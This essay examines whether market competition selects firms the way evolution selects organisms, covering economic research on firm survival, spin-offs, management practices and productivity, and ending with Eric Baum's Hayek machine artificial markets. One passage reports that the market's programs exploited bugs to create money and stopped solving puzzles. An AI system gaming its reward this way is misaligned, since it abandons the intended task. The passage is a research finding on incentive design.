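Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that corporations don't pass on their traits. Much of a corporation's character comes from its top officers, who can't copy themselves as bacteria do. A parent company influences its spin-offs, but far less exactly than DNA shapes offspring. Corporations are also young. Yudkowsky estimates that even if they copied themselves perfectly, they would have had ten generations at most. If only the best eighth of firms had offspring in each generation, ten generations would supply 30 bits of selection by the simplest count, about as much information as four characters of text.

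Yet corporations have complex features, such as supply chains and accounting systems, that take hundreds of bits or more to describe. Yudkowsky attributes these features to human design. Biological mutations are random, so the information comes from selection, whereas a manager proposes a detailed plan that already makes sense, and the company's survival or bankruptcy adds only a few bits. ShinkaEvolve works in much the same way, with a language model in place of the manager.

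In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes what would happen if corporations evolved. The best company of fifty years ago would have copied itself into one industry after another until its descendants had replaced every other company, and more efficient descendants would then have replaced those. This has not happened. Large differences in efficiency persist, successful companies struggle to keep their culture as they grow, and a division that leaves a good company may lack whatever made the parent good. By contrast, a copy of a program such as the game-playing system AlphaZero performs exactly as well as the original.

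Gwern concludes that corporations have variation and selection but not replication. Gwern also suspects that, new technology aside, the average corporation is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago, but has no measurements to support this. No single family of firms has taken over the economy, which is better evidence against replication, but it rules out only very faithful copying combined with a large and general advantage. Firms could still pass on some traits within an industry.

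### Selection without reproduction

Economists have long used natural selection to explain firms, usually without asking whether firms reproduce. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argues that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended. It therefore matters less that managers can't foresee the results of their decisions and so can't reliably choose the most profitable one.

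Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be later, even though none of them planned to be there. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every business owner says they have not changed their workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour even though no individual firm has changed.

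Both examples are single-round selection. The travellers on the right road don't produce new travellers who are better at finding petrol. Alchian adds imitation, a second process that could make selection cumulative. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up on prices. Some copy badly and accidentally end up with something better, which others then copy. Alchian calls imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

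Alchian does not claim that this process finds the best way to run a firm. It can favor a firm that is only better than its rivals, even if all of them are run badly. A firm that improves by trial and error can also get stuck with a method that works better than any small change to it but worse than a very different method. Firms can also survive by luck. If two million people pair off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once its players have won equally many tosses, around a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that it has any trait worth copying.

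In a 1953 passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, Milton Friedman argues that businesses prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do, and lose resources when it doesn't. On this view, economists may assume that firms act as if they maximised profit, even if no manager does the calculation.

The economist Sidney Winter examined this argument in a dissertation and in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), Winter recalls building simple models of an industry and finding that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Selection can favour only behaviour that some firm has already tried, and it requires profitable firms to expand, though their owners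 may prefer to spend the money. A successful firm must also keep behaving the same way as it grows, or its growth won't spread the behaviour that made it succeed. This requirement is a form of inheritance, because the firm has to resemble its own past.

Later work found some support for Friedman in special cases. Blume and Easley built a model in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings and, under reasonable conditions, only profit maximisers survive. But they agree with the economist Tjalling Koopmans's objection that if selection is the reason to believe firms maximise profit, economists should model the selection itself, because it leads to maximisation only in certain circumstances.

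### Routines as the firm's genes

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, propose that what firms inherit is routines, which are repeatable ways of doing things, such as the steps by which an airline prepares a plane for its next flight. Routines contain much of what a firm knows how to do. They depend largely on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words, so they tend to persist inside a firm and are hard to copy perfectly. When results are poor, the firm searches for better routines, and this search corresponds to mutation.

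In Nelson and Winter's models, selection works through firms' growth rather than through reproduction in the usual sense. When a profitable firm doubles in size, twice as much work follows its routines, much as a gene becomes more common when its bearers have more offspring. Good routines can therefore spread without child companies, which answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. However, firms search for new routines deliberately, so the models don't show that selection accounts for most of the routines' design.

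Growth also preserves a routine only if new employees learn it properly. Winter distinguishes the procedure in the manual from what people actually do, which may be quite different. A 1994 experiment on pairs of people by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, which Winter cites, supports the idea that routines are stored in procedural memory, the kind that holds skills like riding a bicycle. If so, a firm can't pass on a routine just by handing over the manual, because new employees have to practise it, preferably alongside people who already know it.

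In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) defend the broadest version of the theory. They argue that variation, inheritance and selection are always needed to explain how a population changes if its members differ, face scarce resources and can pass on solutions to the problems of survival. Firms qualify because their habits, customs and routines carry solutions from one time or place to another.

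Hodgson and Knudsen argue that selection can act on firms even though people plan changes to them, unlike genetic mutations. They say a plan is one more variation that still has to succeed in the world, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether a truly new one will. Intentions also have causes, including habits and experience that earlier selection shaped. Even when managers choose which practices to keep, their firm competes with others whose managers chose differently.

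This is a good reply to the claim that planning rules out selection, but it doesn't show how much selection contributes. Hodgson and Knudsen hold that Darwinian principles are never sufficient without the detailed mechanism of each case, and that the results may be merely tolerable. Their position is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's. A well-planned firm can go through selection and still owe nearly all its design to its planners.

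### Franchises and copied factories

Some companies copy their operations very closely. A new McDonald's or Subway restaurant follows a template that covers the menu, the equipment and the work. The chipmaker Intel sets up new factories with the same machines and settings as a proven one, a method it calls "Copy Exactly". Companies copy every detail because they often don't know which ones matter.

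*Reproducing knowledge* finds that, in a large sample of franchise units, those that departed from the franchise template were more likely to fail than those that followed it. This counts against managers' long-held belief that a new branch should adapt to its surroundings. Gwern's statement that corporations lack replication is also too strong, because parts of them replicate well.

Accurate copying alone doesn't make selection cumulative. A thousand restaurants copied from one template all belong to the first generation. For improvements to build up, a change that works in one restaurant has to get into the template for later ones. This happened with the Big Mac, which a franchisee near Pittsburgh introduced in 1967 and McDonald's put on menus across the United States the following year. But in such cases a person invents the change and managers at head office decide to adopt it. A strict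 franchise also suppresses most of the variation that selection would need.

### What spin-offs inherit

The best evidence that firms inherit traits from other firms comes from spin-offs, which the economist Steven Klepper defined as new firms whose founders had worked for another firm in the same industry. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009), Klepper traced the origins of American car makers and many American chip makers.

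Of the 714 car makers that entered the industry by 1925, 142 were spin-offs. Their chance of leaving the industry in a given year was about a third lower than that of startups whose founders came from outside it. Spin-offs that came from leading firms and began with the most capital had an 87% lower risk than otherwise similar firms. That figure is based on only nine companies, which may have survived as much because of their capital as because of anything their founders had learned. A second group of 24 well-funded spin-offs from leading firms had a 43% lower risk.

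The results for chips are similar. Spin-offs of the twenty largest producers were 84% less likely than other entrants to leave the industry in a given year. However, Klepper could trace parentage thoroughly only for companies big enough to appear on a list of sales, and acknowledges that this may exaggerate the advantage.

Survival data show that the offspring of good firms did well, but not which traits they inherited. Klepper has more direct evidence about one trait, the type of chip a firm made. Fairchild Semiconductor, the first notable chip company in Silicon Valley, led the development of monolithic chips, which have all their components on a single piece of semiconductor. Nearly all the later firms in the valley descended from Fairchild in some way, and 92% of them made monolithic chips when they entered the business, compared with 47% of entrants elsewhere. The initial choice usually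 lasted, since only 13% of the 294 entrants that began with other types ever switched to monolithic chips or added them. Living near Fairchild might also explain the difference, but a related study by Klepper and two colleagues found that spin-offs were more likely to make the particular types of chip their parents made.

More successful firms also tended to have more spin-offs, and selection requires this kind of link between traits and reproduction. Fairchild had 24 known spin-offs, including Intel, National Semiconductor and Signetics, which had the most spin-offs in Silicon Valley after Fairchild itself. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild, Fairchildren, and the Family Tree of Silicon Valley* reports that the stock market never valued Fairchild at more than $2.5 billion, while its surviving descendants are worth an estimated $2 trillion or more.

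But a firm's market share only loosely predicts how many spin-offs it has. Texas Instruments, in Dallas, consistently had a larger share of the market than Fairchild and far fewer spin-offs. Klepper suggests that Fairchild's culture may have encouraged people to leave, or that California made it easier by refusing to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. If so, selection in this industry partly favoured firms for losing staff rather than for making good chips.

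Klepper also points out a problem for the theory of inherited traits: Fairchild's own market share never exceeded 13%, but in 1980 four of its spin-offs together had 32%, so they must have done some things differently. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) attributes spin-offs among car makers to disagreements that led employees to leave and start their own firms. Such a founder takes along most of what the old firm knew and changes one part on purpose, so spin-offs combine inheritance with planned variation.

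Other researchers dispute how much spin-offs contributed to Detroit's rise. Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011), in *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, find that spin-offs played a part but local conditions, such as related industries nearby, mattered more. *Scaling Production* argues that some key firms Klepper counted as spin-offs may not have been. The second criticism is more serious here because the results depend on such small groups that misclassifying a few leading firms could change them.

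Even if Klepper is right about inheritance, firms go through few generations, and each one is long. Fairchild dates from 1957 and Intel from 1968, so one generation took 11 years. At that pace, the 768 generations in the earlier example of a gene with a 3% advantage would take more than 8,000 years. Firms can have much larger advantages than 3%. But even a type of firm that doubled its numbers relative to its rivals every generation would need about 20 generations, or 220 years, to take over an industry of 1,000 firms, and few industries stay the same for that long.

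### How management practices spread

Practices can spread much faster than companies reproduce. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that corporations can copy each other's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. This is what Alchian called imitation, and it is a stronger challenge than spin-offs are. If firms copy practices, the age of corporations no longer limits the number of generations. A firm can also combine practices from many sources, as sexual reproduction combines genes.

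Another reader replied that such copying is rarer than people think. Since the 1930s, W. Edwards Deming and others had encouraged American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control, which uses measurements to find and remove causes of defects. According to this reader, few companies had done so even after the United States created a national quality award in 1987.

Measurements of productivity suggest that useful practices spread slowly. Winter (2012), in *Muddles and Models of Management*, cites a finding that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Winter explains that imitation doesn't close this gap because it is much harder for rivals to see how a company gets its work done than what it sells, and finding out takes time that managers could spend on other things. A practice that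 works in one place may also fail in another. Rivals soon copy a company's business model, since anyone can see what it sells and to whom.

Some of the gap comes from differences in equipment or input quality, but some comes from management. In a 2007 paper, the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, yet many firms were very badly managed. Bad management was more common where competition was weak. It was also more common in family firms that passed control to the eldest son, where good management was often not passed on with the company.

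A survey can't show that the practices caused the success, so Bloom and four colleagues ran an experiment, reported in 2013, that gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. They were already standard elsewhere, and the firms seem not to have adopted them earlier mainly because they lacked information.

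When researchers returned nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firms, but few to other firms. A change of manager was one of the most common reasons for dropping a practice, which fits Yudkowsky's point about key officers.

Losing half in nine years means losing about 7% a year. At that rate, a rare practice that no other firms adopted would become rarer unless the firms using it grew about 8% a year faster than the rest. The plants may have lost these practices unusually fast, since outside consultants had introduced them. But even a much slower rate of loss would be far higher than the rate at which genes are miscopied.

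Practices therefore go through more generations than firms do, but they survive less reliably than genes. When a practice spreads, it is usually because managers and consultants understand, or think they understand, why it works. Much of the information in a practice comes from that understanding and from whoever invented it.

### Is a corporation already an intelligent agent?

Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that markets have already produced intelligent beings, namely corporations. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and corporations do both. They also have goals, make plans and solve problems, and Kuipers thinks Darwinian selection has given them a drive to survive.

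Kuipers argues that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The decision came from a struggle among senior managers, which Kuipers compares to a brain, where signals from many neurons compete until one response wins.

An important weakness of the comparison with neurons is that employees are intelligent before they join a corporation. A single neuron can't understand a contract or design a telephone, so a brain's intelligence has to come from how its neurons work together. Kuipers accepts that most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members, with the rest in documents and databases. Kuipers also thinks corporations lack imagination and had to rely on people like Jobs to picture products that didn't yet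 exist. Gwern similarly argues that markets can weigh offers against one another but depend on somebody inside each firm to do "some real thinking".

A company can design and manufacture a modern airliner, which no single person could do, and it can keep working on a problem after everyone who started the work has retired. But a group doesn't outperform its best members at everything. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves. Voting is a poor way to choose chess moves, and a well-run team might have done better. But a company often has the same difficulty, because the best idea may come from one employee, who then has to persuade the others.

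A corporation could still count as having human-level intelligence on a test of performance alone, because it can give almost any mental task to an employee who can do it. A corporation founded the day before, which had never faced a competitor, would pass for the same reason. A corporation's general intelligence comes from its employees, and selection among firms can at most have improved how those employees work together.

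## How strongly markets select among firms

New firms resemble their parents only loosely, and there are few generations of firms. Selection could still improve an industry if each round of competition favored better firms strongly enough. Survival records show how many firms disappear, and productivity records help show whether the firms that disappeared or shrank were the worse ones.

### How long firms last

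*Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) gives official figures showing that 79.6% of new American businesses survive one year and 50.6% survive five. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) reports that 34.7% of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating ten years later. According to Sherwood News (2025), about one in five businesses survives twenty years and 13% survive thirty.

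These figures imply that the risk of closing falls with age. It is 20% in the first year, about 11% a year over the next four, 7% a year from the fifth to the tenth, and 4% a year in the third decade. Selection would produce this pattern if weak businesses closed early and left the stronger ones. But it would also appear if businesses improved with practice, even if all had started out equally good.

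Large companies show no such pattern. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared from the records within ten years of listing, and a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on how long it had been listed. If markets steadily removed companies with lasting weaknesses, the survivors should have become safer. Either the differences between listed companies don't last, or something else, such as companies becoming more rigid as they age, offsets the effect of removing the weaker ones.

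Firms also often disappear without failing. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the exits that Daepp and colleagues counted, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8%. Buyers may want a company because it is good, so an exit can be a reward for quality.

Survival also depends on when and where a firm opens. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data by region, first-year survival has ranged from 71.4%, for businesses that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008, to 84.6%, for those that opened on the Pacific coast in 2021. The 2008 businesses opened during a financial crisis, and their founders are unlikely to have been so much worse at running a business.

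### Bits from bankruptcy

Suppose the lowest-quality 10% of firms exit each year. Surviving a year shows that a firm was in the best 90%, which supplies log2(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits of information. Fifty years of survival supply 7.6 bits, about as much as one character of text.

Actual survival rates give similar totals. If luck plays no part, a business that lasts ten years is among the best 34.7%, which amounts to 1.5 bits of selection. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 British listed companies survived the 70 years from 1948. Even that survival rate amounts to only 6.3 bits.

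These amounts are much smaller when luck helps determine which firms exit. Suppose half of all firms are good and half are bad, and that 8% of the good ones and 12% of the bad ones exit each year. The overall exit rate starts at 10%, as before, but after one year good firms make up only 51.1% of the survivors, a gain of less than a thousandth of a bit. After 50 years they make up 90%, a total gain of about half a bit.

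Markets select among firms through growth as well as exit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) reports that the average survivor in that group had 9.1 employees in 1995 and 22.7 in 2017. But counting growth doesn't raise the limit on selection by much. If one firm out of 1,000 equal competitors took over its whole industry, that would amount to about 10 bits of selection.

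### Imitation as recombination

These totals assume that each firm succeeds or fails as a whole. In MacKay's model of evolution, recombination greatly raises the limit because selection can act on many genes at once. Firms that copy one another's practices might gain in the same way.

In a simple model, an industry has 1,000 firms, each with 100 practices that are either good or bad. Profit depends only on how many are good, and the average firm starts with 50. In each round, the less profitable half closes and new firms replace it. If each new firm copied one survivor whole, no firm could ever have more good practices than the best original firm, which would have about 66. If new firms instead copied each practice from a different survivor, the average would rise by about four in the first round, pass 66 after four or five rounds, and approach 100 after about 20. Setting 100 practices correctly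 in 20 rounds amounts to five bits per round, compared with only one bit per round from removing half the firms without this mixing.

Imitation would work this well only if, among other things, each practice were useful whatever else the firm does. But a bonus scheme, for example, may help only a firm that measures output properly. Worden raised the same difficulty about genes that are useless without one another.

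Imitators would also have to copy good practices more often than bad ones. In the example, a practice copied from a firm in the more profitable half is the good version only 54% of the time in the first round, because each practice has so little effect on profit. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in profits, this falls to 52%. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that, across many companies, good decisions tend to be more common among those that avoid bankruptcy, but that learning from this is slow and expensive.

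Finally, firms would have to keep what they copy. The Indian textile plants that received free consulting later lost about 7% of their new practices a year. At that rate, a firm with 54 good practices would lose nearly four in a year, almost everything it gained in the first round.

A manager who understands why a practice works can choose correctly much more than 54% of the time and can restore a practice that has lapsed. But the improvement then comes more from that understanding than from selection.

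A company can copy practices more reliably between factories it owns. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) used official surveys that score tens of thousands of American factories on 16 questions about monitoring, targets and staff rewards. Well-managed firms opened better-managed factories than other firms. When they bought a factory, its management, productivity and sales improved. An acquisition can therefore spread good practices even though the acquired company disappears from the records.

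### Where productivity growth comes from

An industry can become more productive because its plants improve or because better plants take business from worse ones. Economists separate the two with a calculation much like Price's equation. In the form that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan prefer, it is:

ΔP = Σ sΔp + Σ (p − P)Δs + Σ ΔpΔs + entry − exit

P is the industry's average productivity, p is a plant's productivity, and s is the plant's share of the industry's output or employment. The first three sums cover plants that stay open. The first measures improvement inside plants, with their original shares held fixed. The second measures the gain when plants that were already above average gain share. The third, the cross term, is positive when the plants that improve also gain share. The entry term is positive when new plants are more productive than the industry's original average. Subtracting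 the exit term adds to growth when the plants that closed were less productive than that average.

Suppose two plants each produce half of an industry's output, with productivities of 100 and 120. Their productivities rise to 102 and 124, and the better plant's share rises to 60%. The industry's average productivity, weighted by output share, rises from 110 to 115.2. Of that 5.2-point gain, 3 points come from improvement inside the plants, 2 from the shift to the better plant, and 0.2 from the cross term.

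Foster and colleagues applied the method to American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour, machinery and materials combined. They also tried a second method that uses each plant's average share over the period. It is less sensitive to errors in the data, but it divides the cross term between the other two terms.

| Share of growth, 1977–87 | Inside plants | Shifts between plants | Cross term | Entry and exit |
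|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Average shares | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |

Entry and exit account for about a quarter under both methods. The results differ for plants that stayed open, mainly because of the cross term, which combines improvement and growth. A plant may grow because it has improved, but errors in measuring output can also make it appear to have done both.

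The results also depend on the period. With average shares, improvement inside plants accounts for about 50% of growth in recessions and about 80% in recoveries. Entry and exit matter more over long periods because more plants have time to open and close.

Newer research supports the overall pattern. *Decomposing Aggregate Productivity* (Pancost and Yeh, 2022) covers all American manufacturers from 1977 to 2012. It finds that most growth happened inside firms and that the rest came mainly from the exit of less productive ones, though the results depend heavily on how researchers measure productivity. *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* (Cherniwchan and Najjar, 2026) shows that applying these methods to only a sample of firms, which is common, gives biased estimates of these shares, and that correcting the bias changes the results for India.

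Entry and exit can matter more elsewhere. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020) finds that in Chile and Korea they accounted for a larger share of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. The clearest exception is American retail in the 1990s. *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan) finds that nearly all productivity growth there came from new stores replacing much less productive ones. But much of this replacement happened inside firms, as chains that copy their stores from a template opened some and closed others.

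Selection may also have weakened. Equitable Growth's *Declining business dynamism and illusive allocative efficiency* reports research finding that the largest part of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2000 came from a decline in shifts towards more productive firms. But Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Productivity Paradox in US Manufacturing*, find that manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2010 in both leading and lagging firms, even though firms spent more on research. They suggest that research has become less effective. If so, firms are failing to produce improvements, and selection among existing firms could not make up for that.

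### Large gaps and weak rewards

Large differences in efficiency persist among firms, although strong selection should quickly remove those that are much less efficient than their rivals. Using data for 1977, the economist Chad Syverson found that, in the average narrowly defined manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produced about four times as much per worker-hour as one at the 10th. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019) reports that in 2015, plants at the 75th percentile generated about 150% more revenue per hour than plants at the 25th.

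A wide gap between firms can reflect better machinery, higher prices, or experimentation, in which many new firms try different methods and the market has not yet selected among them. If experimentation were the main reason, the gaps should be much smaller in mature industries.

Productive firms also don't grow much faster than others. In a 2015 paper, Giovanni Dosi and three colleagues compared manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity explained at most about a fifth of the differences in how fast firms grew, and most of that came from recent changes in productivity, not from its level. Even this may overstate how much efficiency helps firms grow, because growth can also make a firm look more productive. A factory that receives more orders than expected, for example, uses its machines more fully.

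Foster and colleagues measured how far markets had moved production towards more productive plants. In the average manufacturing industry, multifactor productivity was 5% higher in 1977, and about 6% higher in 1987, than it would have been if every plant had been the same size. These gains are small, given that the best plants produce nearly twice as much as the worst from the same inputs.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), growing and newly opened American workplaces added 7.8 million jobs in the last quarter of 2025, while shrinking and closing ones lost 7.2 million. These changes are large, but the covariance in Price's equation depends on how closely they follow quality, and they follow it only loosely.

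### Startups

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young, risky companies, select much more strictly. They fund only about one in a thousand new American firms. Paul Gompers and three colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that they consider about 100 companies for each one they fund. Choosing one in 100 supplies 6.6 bits, which is more than 40 years of exits at 10% a year would supply.

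But investors are poor at predicting which companies will succeed. In a 2014 paper, William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared the scores one large venture firm gave companies before investing in them with the companies' later performance. The correlation was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in performance. The firm had already rejected the companies it liked least, so it may have judged the full pool of applicants better than this.

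The same paper shows that a few companies produce much of the return. Among startups that American venture capitalists first funded between 1985 and 2009, more than half lost money for their investors. About 6% returned more than five times the investment, and these produced around half of the money returned. Investors therefore look for a small chance of an enormous success, and may reject a solid business that can't grow very large. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, investors most often named the founding team as the most important factor. This favours able people, but a new company can't copy another company's founders.

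Feedback is also slow. The median American technology company that went public in 2021 was about 12 years old. Investors learn something sooner because a startup usually has to raise money several times, and they can drop it at each round. But an investor who waits for final results will see only three or four generations of startups in a career.

Gwern suggests in another essay, *Timing Technology*, that these failures may amount to an efficient collective search. Many ideas are good but too early, and nobody can tell in advance when the supporting technology or the customers will be ready. The online grocer Webvan went bankrupt in 2001, but Instacart began delivering groceries successfully in 2012, when its shoppers could use smartphones. If every founder waited for proof, nobody would find out when an idea had become workable. Overconfident founders keep retrying such ideas, and together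 they try many possibilities that no careful individual would risk.

Gwern compares this to Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best, so it mostly tries promising options but occasionally returns to doubtful ones. Such a search can be efficient even if most attempts fail, provided the rare successes are valuable enough to make up for the failures. But it is cumulative only if later founders learn from earlier attempts. Investors and former employees carry some lessons to the next company, but a failed startup often leaves little public record of why it failed.

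### Selection or incentive

Competition can improve an industry without any selection. A manager who fears bankruptcy may work harder, look for waste or copy a rival, and improve the firm so much that it never comes close to failing. Such improvements are designed under pressure, need no inheritance, and could occur even if every firm survived and kept its market share.

Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* argues that selection is important. It describes four hypothetical firms with 20 employees each, in which 20, 15, 10 and 5 employees cooperate while the rest work against their colleagues. The least cooperative firm is the least efficient and closes, and the most cooperative one doubles in size to replace it. The number of cooperative people in the industry rises from 50 to 65, although no manager has tried to make anyone more cooperative.

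The example assumes that all 20 new employees of the expanding firm cooperate as well as the first 20. The essay compares this with an experiment in which the biologist William Muir bred hens from the cages that produced the most eggs, and production rose by 160% within a few generations. Those hens inherited their parents' temperament, whereas new employees have to learn how a firm works.

In two industries facing competition, most of the productivity growth came from changes at existing sites. In the early 1980s, cheap ore from Brazil threatened the iron mines around the Great Lakes. The economist James Schmitz found that productivity at the American and Canadian mines, which had changed little for years, doubled within a few years. Most of the gain came from new working practices at mines that stayed open. In the American steel industry between 1977 and 1987, small mills that melted scrap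 took business from large traditional plants. But Foster and colleagues, using the method based on original shares, attribute 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour to improvement inside existing plants. Many of those plants cut their workforce and installed new equipment.

In a 2020 paper, Matthew Backus tried to separate the two effects of competition directly by studying plants that make ready-mixed concrete. The concrete hardens so quickly that plants can compete only with nearby rivals. Backus found that plants with more local competition were more productive, mainly because competition made existing plants more efficient, not because it drove out the worst.

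Bloom and colleagues give selection a larger role. In their model of American manufacturing, making customers less sensitive to price reduces total output by 10%, because badly managed plants close more slowly and well-managed ones expand more slowly. This result comes from a simulation. Backus compared real markets, but only in the concrete industry, which may not be typical. Bloom and colleagues also find that only about a quarter of the American lead in management over other countries comes from the stronger tendency of well-managed firms to be large, while the rest comes from better average management.

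In manufacturing, where the evidence is best, more productivity growth comes from people improving the firms they already run than from better firms replacing worse ones. Competition drives some of that improvement, but firms also buy better machines from suppliers and benefit from public research, and some managers would improve their firms without any pressure. Some of the remaining growth depends on design as well as selection, since a new plant may replace an old one because engineers designed it better.

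## Artificial markets and competition among AI models

Firms pass on their traits badly, partly because new employees have to relearn much of the firm's knowledge. A computer can copy a program exactly, any number of times, so competition is much more likely to accumulate improvements in a market of programs.

The computer scientist Eric Baum built artificial markets in the 1990s and named them after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has.

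### How the Hayek machine works

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a Hayek machine that learns to solve puzzles. It consists of hundreds of small programs, each with its own money, and it runs as a series of auctions:

1. Each program examines the puzzle, works out which moves it would make, and estimates the value of the position they would lead to. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
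2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves.
3. It then receives the winning bid from the next auction, along with any reward its moves have earned.
4. A program that becomes rich enough creates an altered copy of itself, gives the copy some starting money and takes a share of its profits.
5. The system deletes any program whose money falls below its starting sum.

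Suppose a solved puzzle pays 10. Program A clears some blocks, and program B then finishes the stack. A wins the first auction with a bid of 5, which goes to the system because there is no previous winner. B wins the next with a bid of 8, which goes to A, and then collects the reward of 10. A has made 3 and B has made 2, although only B received the reward. If a rival that can also finish the stack outbids B with 9, A makes 4. A program that scrambles the blocks has to sell a position that no other program will bid for, so it loses money whenever it wins an auction and soon goes broke.

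The auctions therefore solve a credit assignment problem without a central judge. They also provide cumulative selection in the full sense, because useful programs have more offspring and the offspring inherit their code. The parent stays in the market unchanged, so a harmful mutation costs the parent some money but doesn't damage its existing abilities.

### Why the money has to add up

The payment rule comes from the computer scientist John Holland, who called it the bucket brigade because each program pays the one before it, like people passing buckets along a line to fight a fire. In Holland's "classifier systems" of the 1980s, simple if-then rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board, where other rules could respond to them. These systems rarely kept up a chain of more than a few rules, so they couldn't solve problems that take many steps.

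Baum and Durdanovic blame unclear ownership. Many of Holland's rules were active at once and usually shared any reward. If five rules are active when a reward of 10 arrives, each gets 2, including any that hindered the others. A rule can therefore gain by being active at the right moment, even if it makes the whole system worse. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the requirement that money be conserved, so that whatever one program pays, another receives. Baum added strict property rights. Only one program at a time owns the puzzle, and only that program can act on it, sell it or collect the reward.

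If programs can't create money by trading, and none of them accepts a bad deal, a new program can profit only by increasing what the system earns from solving puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic tested this by breaking their own rules. Whenever a bug or a deliberate change let programs create money, the programs learned to do so and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a tax drained money too quickly, the market collapsed into essentially random programs. When they chose the winner by lottery, with higher bids only improving the odds, the market never solved problems of more than six blocks.

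### What the market learned

The main test was a stacking puzzle called Blocks World. One stack of coloured blocks is the target, and a matching set of blocks is spread over three other stacks. The programs have to copy the target by moving one block at a time and then declare that they have finished. They earn nothing for a partly correct stack. With three colours, there are about 10^95 possible targets of 200 blocks.

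Starting from random code, the best run learned to solve almost 90% of the 200-block problems. Other learning methods, including a neural network, solved problems of at most eight blocks. The market's programs, about 1,000 in all, developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. A few removed wrong blocks, the great majority added right ones, and others detected a finished stack and ended the game.

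That run used a hand-written function that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, the market reached about 50 blocks. The neural network reached eight with the function and four without it. Planning programs, which are given the goal at the start and search for a solution to one problem at a time, had solved 100 blocks in an easier version of the puzzle.

The market also learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube, putting about 10 of the 20 movable pieces in place, which is further than many people get. It then stopped improving, because as more of the cube is solved, making progress without undoing earlier work takes a longer sequence of moves. A longer sequence needs longer code, and partly correct code earns nothing.

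If each instruction is one of 20 kinds and only one sequence works, random changes would find a sequence of five instructions about once in 3 million tries, and one of ten about once in 10 trillion. With a computer a thousand times faster, the market could find sequences only two or three instructions longer. Worden raised the same difficulty about organs whose parts are useless on their own.

Baum and Durdanovic tried to get around this by letting some programs earn money for designing others. These designers performed 30% to 50% better than a control group whose designs the system replaced with random mutations. But the designers used so much computing time that the market as a whole did no better than the simpler version.

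### Why neural networks won instead

The auctions show which program deserves credit but, unlike backpropagation, not how to improve it, so improvements still have to come from random changes to its code. Baum's programs also depended on a vocabulary that people had chosen. In one version, they couldn't represent a single piece of the cube until Baum and Durdanovic added that concept. Each market learned one kind of puzzle, and Baum and Durdanovic left open whether knowledge could transfer to another.

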